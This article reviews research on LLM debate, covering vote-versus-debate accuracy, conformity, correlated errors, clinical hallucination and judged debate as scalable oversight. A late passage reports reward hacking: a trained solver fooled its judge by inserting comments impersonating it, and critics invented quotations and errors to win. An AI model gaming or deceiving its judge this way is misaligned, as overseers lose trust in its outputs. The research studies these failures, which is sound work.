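Another theorem supports debate. Hu and co-authors proved it in 2025, and Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it beside the constant-belief result. In this account, each answer is evidence about a hidden idea, such as the correct reading of a problem. A copy updates its belief in each idea according to how well the idea explains what the others wrote:

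belief in idea after reading ∝ belief before × P(answer 1 | idea) × P(answer 2 | idea) × …

Suppose a copy starts out thinking that 1884 and 1887 are equally likely as the year the Tolsby bridge opened. Two peers write only "1884", and each of these answers is 1.25 times as likely if 1884 is correct as if 1887 is. A third writes that work began in 1884 and took three years, so the bridge opened in 1887. That answer is four times as likely if 1887 is correct as if 1884 is. The odds in favour of 1887 are then 4 / (1.25 × 1.25) = 2.56, a probability of 72%, whereas a vote among the three peers would choose 1884.

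The theorem requires at least one first answer that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. Discussion can then amplify that answer, and under some further conditions the debate's result is more likely to be right than the first vote. But discussion could also amplify an invented reason that sounds just as specific, so the benefit of debate depends largely on whether models can tell sound arguments from fluent ones.

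Even when its conditions hold, the theorem compares debate with a vote on the models' first answers, not with a vote on as many answers as the whole debate produces. It therefore doesn't settle Huang and colleagues' objection.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theorems describe different situations. Discussion among equals neither helps nor hurts, but discussion can help when one participant has something better to offer. Their system, LASE, lets one model answer alone and consults peers, one at a time, only if the model assigned low probability to the words of its answer or similar probabilities to several alternatives. They report accuracy comparable to full debate with about 1.3 times the tokens of a single answer. Their proof that the method improves accuracy assumes that consulting peers does no harm on average when none of them has the right answer, which is much of what is in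 dispute.

### A ledger of answers lost and corrected

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, September 2026) reports on 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. In each debate, three copies of one model answered a question, then discussed it for three rounds. The researchers recorded whether the majority answer was right before and after the discussion.

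They then compared the final answers with the first vote in the 6,525 debates by four small open-weight models. After that vote, debate lost a correct majority in 251 cases and corrected a wrong one in 804. Debate therefore produced 553 more correct answers than stopping at the first vote would have, raising accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

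| | Debates | First vote right (%) | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities corrected | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7 | 86 | 98 | +0.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6 | 112 | 174 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3 | 50 | 461 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0 | 3 | 71 | +34.0 |

This result seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who found that debate did worse than the first vote. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The two Qwen3 models account for 532 of the 804 corrections. For Llama and Phi together, debate increased the number of correct answers by 74 out of 4,164 questions, or 1.8 points, which is similar in size to the differences Choi and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests.

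The Qwen3 results may also reflect weak first answers more than the value of discussion. Qwen3-8B's first votes were right only 28.0% of the time, yet in another part of the same paper the model answered 59.8% of 188 similar questions correctly on its own. Something in the debate set-up, such as a limit on length, may have made the first answers less accurate. If so, the debate would have corrected errors that the set-up had caused, as some self-reviews did.

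Such details can greatly change the results. Four newer Qwen models appear to have reached a length limit while still reasoning, so most of their replies stopped before giving an answer. A set of 1,255 debates that included these models had 129 losses and 97 corrections. When Li and colleagues reran the four models with reasoning mode off, the set had 22 losses and 23 corrections, which cancel almost exactly, as the constant-belief theorem predicts.

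A debate in the ledger takes 12 answers, while the first vote takes three. The results therefore show that nine more answers, given after discussion, improved on the first three. They don't show that debate would beat a vote among 12 answers given without discussion. Choi and colleagues also compared a long debate with a vote that used fewer answers, so the vote's wins in their experiments are stronger evidence than debate's wins in the ledger.

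A vote of three is also a weak baseline. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, compared with 68% for five. When all three voters gave different answers, the software chose the alphabetically first one. If discussion then led them to agree on the right answer, this was counted as a correction in the ledger.

Across the four models, this kind of debate corrected 23.8% of wrong majority votes and overturned 8.0% of right ones. At those rates, debate raises accuracy if the first vote is right less than about 75% of the time, and the first votes here were right 48% of the time. A stronger model could start above 75% and lose accuracy at the same rates, though its rates would probably differ. GPT-5.4-mini started at 71.5% and gained 4.5 points, as 200 debates corrected ten wrong majorities and overturned one right one.

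### Reading others or rereading oneself

Li and colleagues also tested reasoning models, using a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion. Two groups of model copies started from the same first answers and wrote the same number of answers. Copies in one group read their peers' answers, while copies in the other received the same instructions but saw only their own previous answer.

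Across 12 settings, models' votes were 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate when the models read each other's answers before revising than when they revised privately, if a tied vote counts as wrong. But private revision left more ties. When ties were instead scored as the average result of picking one of the tied answers at random, reading each other's answers ranged from 1.6 points better to 0.4 points worse. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from leaving fewer ties.

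Disagreement among models can be a reason for the system to abstain. A debate that turns disagreement into agreement removes that reason, so reaching a decision isn't always an advantage when the goal is to reduce hallucination.

Debate still changed answers in both directions when the models reasoned at length first. In the 11 tests of reasoning models, final accuracy was 0 to 5.4 points higher than in the first vote. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b gained 4.1 points on MMLU-Pro at low reasoning effort (from 69.2% to 73.3%) and 2.4 points at medium effort. When models reasoned more before the debate, fewer of their initial majority answers were wrong, so debate had fewer errors to correct.

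### Under one token limit

Answers vary in length, so methods that generate the same number of answers can use different amounts of computation. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave every method the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. Two 8-billion-parameter models answered 150 GSM8K problems and 300 MuSiQue questions, each of which requires combining two to four facts. In the debate, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a moderator gave the verdict.

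| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Debate won only one of the four comparisons outright. Although both methods had the same token limit, the median vote on MuSiQue used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while the median debate used between 422 and 518. Llama's gain from debate therefore came with several times as much text as voting.

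The token limit may have hurt debate on GSM8K, since each copy had only 192 tokens for its first solution, while a single answer could use all 960. Ministral's vote used a higher sampling temperature than its single answer, and some of the samples contained garbled arithmetic or no readable answer, so debate's win over that vote is weak evidence that debate works better.

Hu and colleagues then looked at when debate helped, using Llama's results on MuSiQue:

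| Three independent answers | Questions | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

They conclude that disagreement among the answers shows where debate can do little harm, not where it corrects a larger share of wrong votes. Debate corrected between 25% and 28% of the wrong votes in every row. But when all three answers differed, only about 12 of the 74 votes were right before the debate, so debate had few right votes to change. When all three agreed, about 66 were right.

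This suggests saving compute by voting on three answers and starting a debate only if all three differ. This policy scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each model. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The policy misses every case in which the model gives the same wrong answer three times, the kind of hallucination that sampling can't expose either. According to the paper's abstract, these unanimous errors make up 66% of the cases debate helped, but its table shows 17 out of 47, or 36%. The 66% figure matches the share of cases in which at least two of the three answers agreed.

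Hu and colleagues tried to find those errors by asking Llama why its unanimous answer might be wrong and whether to change that answer. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, right or wrong, perhaps because the wording of the prompt invited a change. Debating all 127 questions would not have helped either, because debate corrected 17 wrong answers but spoiled 18 right ones.

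## When do debating models correct one another, and when do they spread an error?

Models correct one another most reliably when several of them already have the right answer. When most of them are wrong, discussion tends to spread the error, and a detailed false argument spreads it further. In the most direct test of hallucination, working in groups clearly reduced false and unsupported claims for only one of four models.

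### How a group loses a right answer

Suppose one copy of a model correctly answers that the Tolsby bridge opened in 1887, and two others answer 1884. The first copy may switch to 1884 because that answer is more common, or because another copy describes a grand opening that year with invented details. Even if the first copy keeps 1887, the majority vote will be 1884.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, looked for all of these losses in teams of ten copies of one small open-weight model. Each copy first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it saw the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, then answered again. The team then voted. In a solo-revision control, the copies had the same instructions but saw only their own previous answers. In another control, they saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, which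 puts larger and less common numbers into school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Debate | Solo revision | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
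| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Debate did worse than solo revision in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better with unrelated reasoning than with its peers' reasoning about the actual problem, perhaps because the unrelated solutions contained useful arithmetic steps.

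The evidence for conformity is strongest for Qwen. On MMLU-Hard, its copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. That figure probably includes many copies that had already given that answer, since only 12.9% of right answers became wrong between rounds. Better evidence of conformity is that 90.1% of the copies agreed after debate, compared with 81.7% after solo revision, even though the debating teams were right less often.

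On GSM-Hard, Ministral's copies dropped 70.0% of their right answers after reading their peers' replies. They were not simply joining a majority, because they agreed with one another less than after solo revision. Debate lowered accuracy by 28 points and unrelated reasoning lowered it by 17, so much of the damage may have come from having other text in the prompt, whatever its content. On MMLU-Hard, where replies could be almost three times as long, Ministral dropped only 14.8% of its right answers.

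Voting also discarded right answers. For 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, at least one Ministral copy found the right answer, but the team's vote was right on 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. Similar gaps on MMLU-Hard are weaker evidence of this, because if ten copies guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

### When debate beats solo revision

Li and colleagues found the opposite in reasoning models. In all eleven of their tests, three copies of a model gave more right answers when they debated than when they revised alone, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The largest gap was 50 right answers on 1,324 hard mathematics problems, for gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort.

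The two studies differ in both the number of copies and the type of model, so either could explain the disagreement. Ties also account for much of the gap in the reasoning models. Bertalanič and Fortuna settled ties by the copies' stated confidence, so the ties that remained after solo revision hurt its results less in their study.

Errors still spread among reasoning models. When copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B debated 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, they lost a correct majority on 87 questions and corrected a wrong majority on only 42. Accuracy stayed at 47.2% because debate also turned at least 45 undecided votes into correct answers.

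### Conformity, persuasion and plain instability

A model that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it anyway. To isolate the effect of peers, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered its own first answer under each of three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

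| When the answer changed | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no peer information | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only with peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only with their reasoning too | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Of the 5,200 answers, 37% changed without any peer information. Of the answers that stayed the same without it, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only its peers' answers, which Hao and colleagues call conformity. The 487 changes that happened only when the copy saw its peers' reasoning come closest to persuasion, and they spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected. Each copy answered only once under each condition, so some random changes that matched a peer's answer probably count as conformity or persuasion.

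Conformity can correct an error only if some peer is right. Among the wrong copies that had kept their answer without peers, about half had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues then constructed sets of four peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right peer. One right peer raised it only to 14.0%, while two raised it to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

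The copies were somewhat able to tell right answers from wrong ones. At equal levels of peer support, copies that were wrong adopted an available right answer 33.1% of the time, while copies that were right adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time. Adding the peers' reasoning raised these rates to 40.4% and 32.1%, but did not widen the gap between them.

A false argument can make a model much more likely to adopt a wrong answer. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues had one peer give a wrong answer with or without a plausible argument for it. Adding the argument raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus, and from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce, because the experiment used questions on which GPT-4o had already adopted a peer's wrong answer.

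Models can appear to conform to peers even when there are none. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small models by inserting six lines that asserted the same wrong answer, without attributing them to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the rate to 79.4%, but attributing them to unnamed people lowered it to 57.4%. Repeating the right answer corrected 63.1% of wrong ones. A debate transcript in which several copies give the same answer contains this kind of repetition, so it can change a model's answer even if the model gives no special weight to its peers.

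Making models less likely to change their answers doesn't solve the problem. Hao and colleagues took the 20% of copies most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted them to judge independently. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and there was no detectable gain in accuracy. To do better, the system would need a way to identify which peers are right.

The gains for individual copies also didn't carry over to the group. On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 45.9% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning and 42.2% after solo revision. But across all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time in both cases, because the exchange corrected 107 votes and made 107 others wrong. The exchange also used 57% more tokens.

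### What agreement is worth after a debate

Three copies that agree after a debate offer less confirmation than three that agree independently. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much less by calculating how many independent voters a group is worth. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

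Three voters with unrelated errors count as three. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

Batra and colleagues tested three small models, running twelve rounds of debate among three copies of each. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, the three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after revising alone for the same number of rounds.

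In shorter, three-round debates, accuracy rose by about one percentage point over the first vote for two of the models, and the third showed no clear gain. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after these debates than after solo revision. A system that abstains when its copies disagree would therefore present more false answers as settled.

Many changes of answer happened before the model worked through the question again. Batra and colleagues interrupted copies of a model that had just read their peers' responses and made them answer immediately. When a copy went on to change its answer, this forced answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% when copies revised alone.

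### Different models instead of copies

Using different models reduces the correlation between errors but doesn't eliminate it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. By the formula above, three answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.07 independent estimates, and three from different models to about 1.37. Answers from thirty different models would be equivalent to only 1.65.

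Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

A vote also gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

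Debate can make a group of models less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B debate in different teams of three. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the accuracy of a team with one GPT and two Mistral copies fell from 65.8% in the first vote to 58.8% after debate. A team with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, still far below the 82.6% that GPT scored alone. On CommonSenseQA, all ten teams lost accuracy, though some of the losses were small enough to be chance. Telling the models they would be paid for each right answer did not reduce the harmful changes of answer.

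The largest comparison supports mixing models but not having them debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 230 mixed teams of small models. Voting among answers from several models substantially beat the best single model, and debate generally did not improve on voting when both methods generated the same number of answers from the same models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed debating teams scored between the worst and best single-model teams.

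Debate did better in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), which paired seven small models in all 21 combinations and asked about etiquette in 75 countries. The two models exchanged feedback, and a larger model settled any remaining disagreement. This beat the models' single answers in 20 of the 21 pairs. Llama-3 and EXAONE-3 each scored about 64% alone and 75.4% together. At least one of them had been right on 87.5% of the questions, so one was often right where the other was wrong. But the larger model scored 79.2% by itself, which only two of the pairs matched. The larger model doesn't account for the whole gain, since the smaller models' own answers usually improved as well.

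Training can help models make better use of their peers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a mixed team of two small Qwen models trained this way gained an average of 5.0 points from debate and improved on all four tests.

### Varied first answers and weighted confidence

The theorem that debate leaves belief unchanged on average assumes that every answer a copy reads counts equally. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each answer counts in proportion to its stated confidence.

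Take again the copy with weights of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, which reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. Suppose right answers now come with higher confidence and add 2 to the matching weight, while wrong answers add 1. Then

expected new belief = 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63

Belief in the right answer now rises on average. If every answer adds 2, the expected belief stays at 0.6, so equally high confidence in every answer makes no difference. If wrong answers add 2 and right ones add 1, the expected belief falls to about 0.57. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, belief in the right answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

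Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning. For an answer with stated confidence w, between 0 and 1, the confidence part of the reward is proportional to

z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer loses only 0.11, but a wrong one loses 2.30. The model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The training also rewarded correct answers, so that the model would learn to use its peers' confidence when revising.

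They also varied the first answers by sampling ten and choosing five that included as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's debates with at least one correct first answer from 79% to 91%. Used alone, this method beat a plain vote in 11 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight question sets, some of which overlapped. But it can weaken a correct majority because it removes repeated answers.

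With both changes, debate beat the vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Debate had an advantage, because it used more samples and a model with extra training. But the confidence reward seems to matter, since training the models without it, only to pick the best answer, gave lower accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

Confident hallucinations are a hard case for weighting by confidence. A model can be well calibrated over thousands of questions and still be highly confident in one false date, and the weighting then spreads that error faster.

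### Hallucinations inside medical explanations

Most debate experiments score only the final answer, which can be right even if the explanation contains invented facts. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) also scored the claims inside the explanations. They gave four models 200 items from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's records, and finding unsupported statements in hospital summaries. Reasoning modes were off.

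Each model worked alone and in three kinds of group, all made up of copies of that model:

- In the panel, three specialists answered separately. A moderator wrote the final answer and had instructions to keep only points that at least two specialists supported.
- In the debate, three copies exchanged answers for two rounds before another copy wrote the final answer.
- In the hierarchy, three copies made proposals, three more improved on them, and a final copy combined the results.

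Another model, acting as a judge, split each explanation into claims. For exam questions, it checked the claims against a human-written explanation and a collection of medical texts. For the other tasks, it checked whether the claims contradicted the patient's documents or one another.

The change in hallucination was statistically clear in 12 of the 36 comparisons between a group and the same model working alone. Hallucination fell in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. Groups did better on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so a better score did not reliably mean fewer hallucinations.

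A panel can replace one kind of error with another. When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered the exam questions with the panel, the average share of claims that the references contradicted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that they could neither confirm nor refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. The total rose from about 20% to 22%. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, because the references do not cover all of medicine. But the two-specialist rule did not keep unsupported claims out, perhaps because copies of one model tend to add the same ones.

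Increasing the groups from three copies to seven made little difference, but changing the model that wrote the final answer mattered much more. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama-3.2-3B as the final writer in the hierarchy, the share of contradicted claims on exam questions fell from 0.148 to 0.044, although Llama still wrote all the proposals. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 0.042, so the mixed group did about as well as its stronger member. The rate was also low, at 0.031, when Llama wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals.

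These rates depend on a judge whose task is difficult even for people. Two human annotators agreed on only 64% of the factual claims they both checked. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Repairing flagged claims

Every group in the clinical study includes a step in which a model revises text written by copies of itself. Jang and colleagues therefore tested how well each model could correct its own errors when told what they were. They listed the claims the judge had flagged in the explanations each model had written alone. For the exam questions, they also included the passage that contradicted a claim, or a note that the references did not support it. The model then answered the question again with this list in its prompt, but without its earlier explanation.

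GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of contradicted claims on exam questions by 53%, from 0.042 to 0.020, and the share of unsupported claims by 33%. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced both by smaller amounts. Qwen3-32B reduced only contradicted claims, by 19%, and Llama-3.2-3B did not measurably improve. Because these figures are shares of claims, they don't measure whether the new explanations kept all the true claims in the old ones.

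The models that repaired their errors best also fared best in groups:

| Average change in hallucination rate | After seeing flagged errors | When working in groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.025 | −0.011 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −0.018 | +0.002 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.007 | +0.013 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.003 | +0.017 |

Two rankings of only four models would match by chance one time in 24, so the match is weak evidence that the ability to repair errors determines whether groups help. The experiment also told the models what their errors were, while a debating group has to find them, and models are generally worse at finding errors than at repairing them. That may be why DeepSeek-V4.1-flash made fewer unsupported claims when given a list of its errors, but more when it worked in a panel.

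## Does arguing opposite sides help a judge find the truth?

Hearing two models argue opposite sides helps a judge most when the models can quote evidence that the judge cannot otherwise see. When the judge already has everything needed to answer, debate helps some judges and misleads others. Debate is still usually better than hearing one model argue alone.

### The case for debate

The debates described so far end in a vote among the participants, but in judged debate a separate judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each can improve its chances by exposing the other's mistakes.

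The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep every further detail consistent with the false answer, while the opponent needs to find only one detail that fails. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers up to one million. She must also be wrong about the lower or upper half of the range, and Bob points out which one. They keep halving the range, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without counting all the primes.

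Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. From six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the six pixels, the one arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when its opponent did not have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

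Neither program could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. Two copies of a model defended the two answers for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story.

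The comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Debate did not fully replace reading the story, since a model judge that had the text scored 92.5%. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had picked weak quotations. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy. Excluding the judgments they made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%, so a system could abstain when a judge is unsure.

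Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them generate up to 16 arguments and having another model choose the most convincing one. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

Their rating system, borrowed from chess, shows why the two can differ. Let g be a model's rating when it defends right answers minus its rating when it defends wrong ones. When two copies of the model debate, the judge's expected accuracy is

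1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

Accuracy is 50% when g is 0 and 76% when g is 200. Making both sides equally more persuasive would not change accuracy. It rose because the extra persuasiveness helped the honest side more. A consultant has no opponent, so if it became persuasive enough to win every time, the judge would be right only when the consultant had the right answer, which is half the time.

### When the judge lacks skill

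A judge may also have all the information but be unable to work out the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using nine sets of two-option questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

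Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four judges. Giving the judge the article worked even better. So when a reliable source exists, showing it to the judge is better than having two models argue about it.

On text questions with no information hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, perhaps because the model was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

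In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it prefers rather than one it is assigned. When a single consultant chose its own answer, judges were about equally convinced when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat more likely to reject right ones. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so judges had to gain more than five percentage points of accuracy on its wrong answers to offset each point lost on its right ones (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25).

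Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a critic helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. In debate, a critic, a copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. Consultancy had no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

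| Debater | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Because these two differences occurred together, and there were only five pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also halved, to 7.3 points, with a simpler prompt.

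Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a single critique would have been enough.

### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to shape how models behave, which requires training them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems to play both a solver and a critic. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The training did not use the correct answers.

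In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30% of the way through training, the solver did this in about 90% of cases. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the last two. Its steadiness may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

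The critic also learned tricks. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Against a weakened judge, it made up quotations and errors. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them for winning, and they became as adversarial as the others. A limit of up to 150 words kept the debates balanced but made subtle errors harder to explain.

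Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The earlier finding that persuasiveness favours the truth therefore isn't guaranteed to hold during training. Choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a judge than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning.

### Debates about facts

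Factual claims often lack the information a judge needs to check them, whereas solutions to mathematics and programming problems contain much of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text and no software to verify quotations. Judges chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

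People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. These changes make the evidence for debate over consultancy look stronger than it is. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, so the final gap of nine points could be chance, and the debate group started with more errors to correct. The debate group's final accuracy was also far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations, although the questions were different.

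Combining several people's judgments after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

Results for model judges were mixed:

| Judge's accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
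| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. After reading both arguments, Gemma did no better than chance. These results are close to the 2024 pattern for judges with access to all the information, including the harm to a very small judge.

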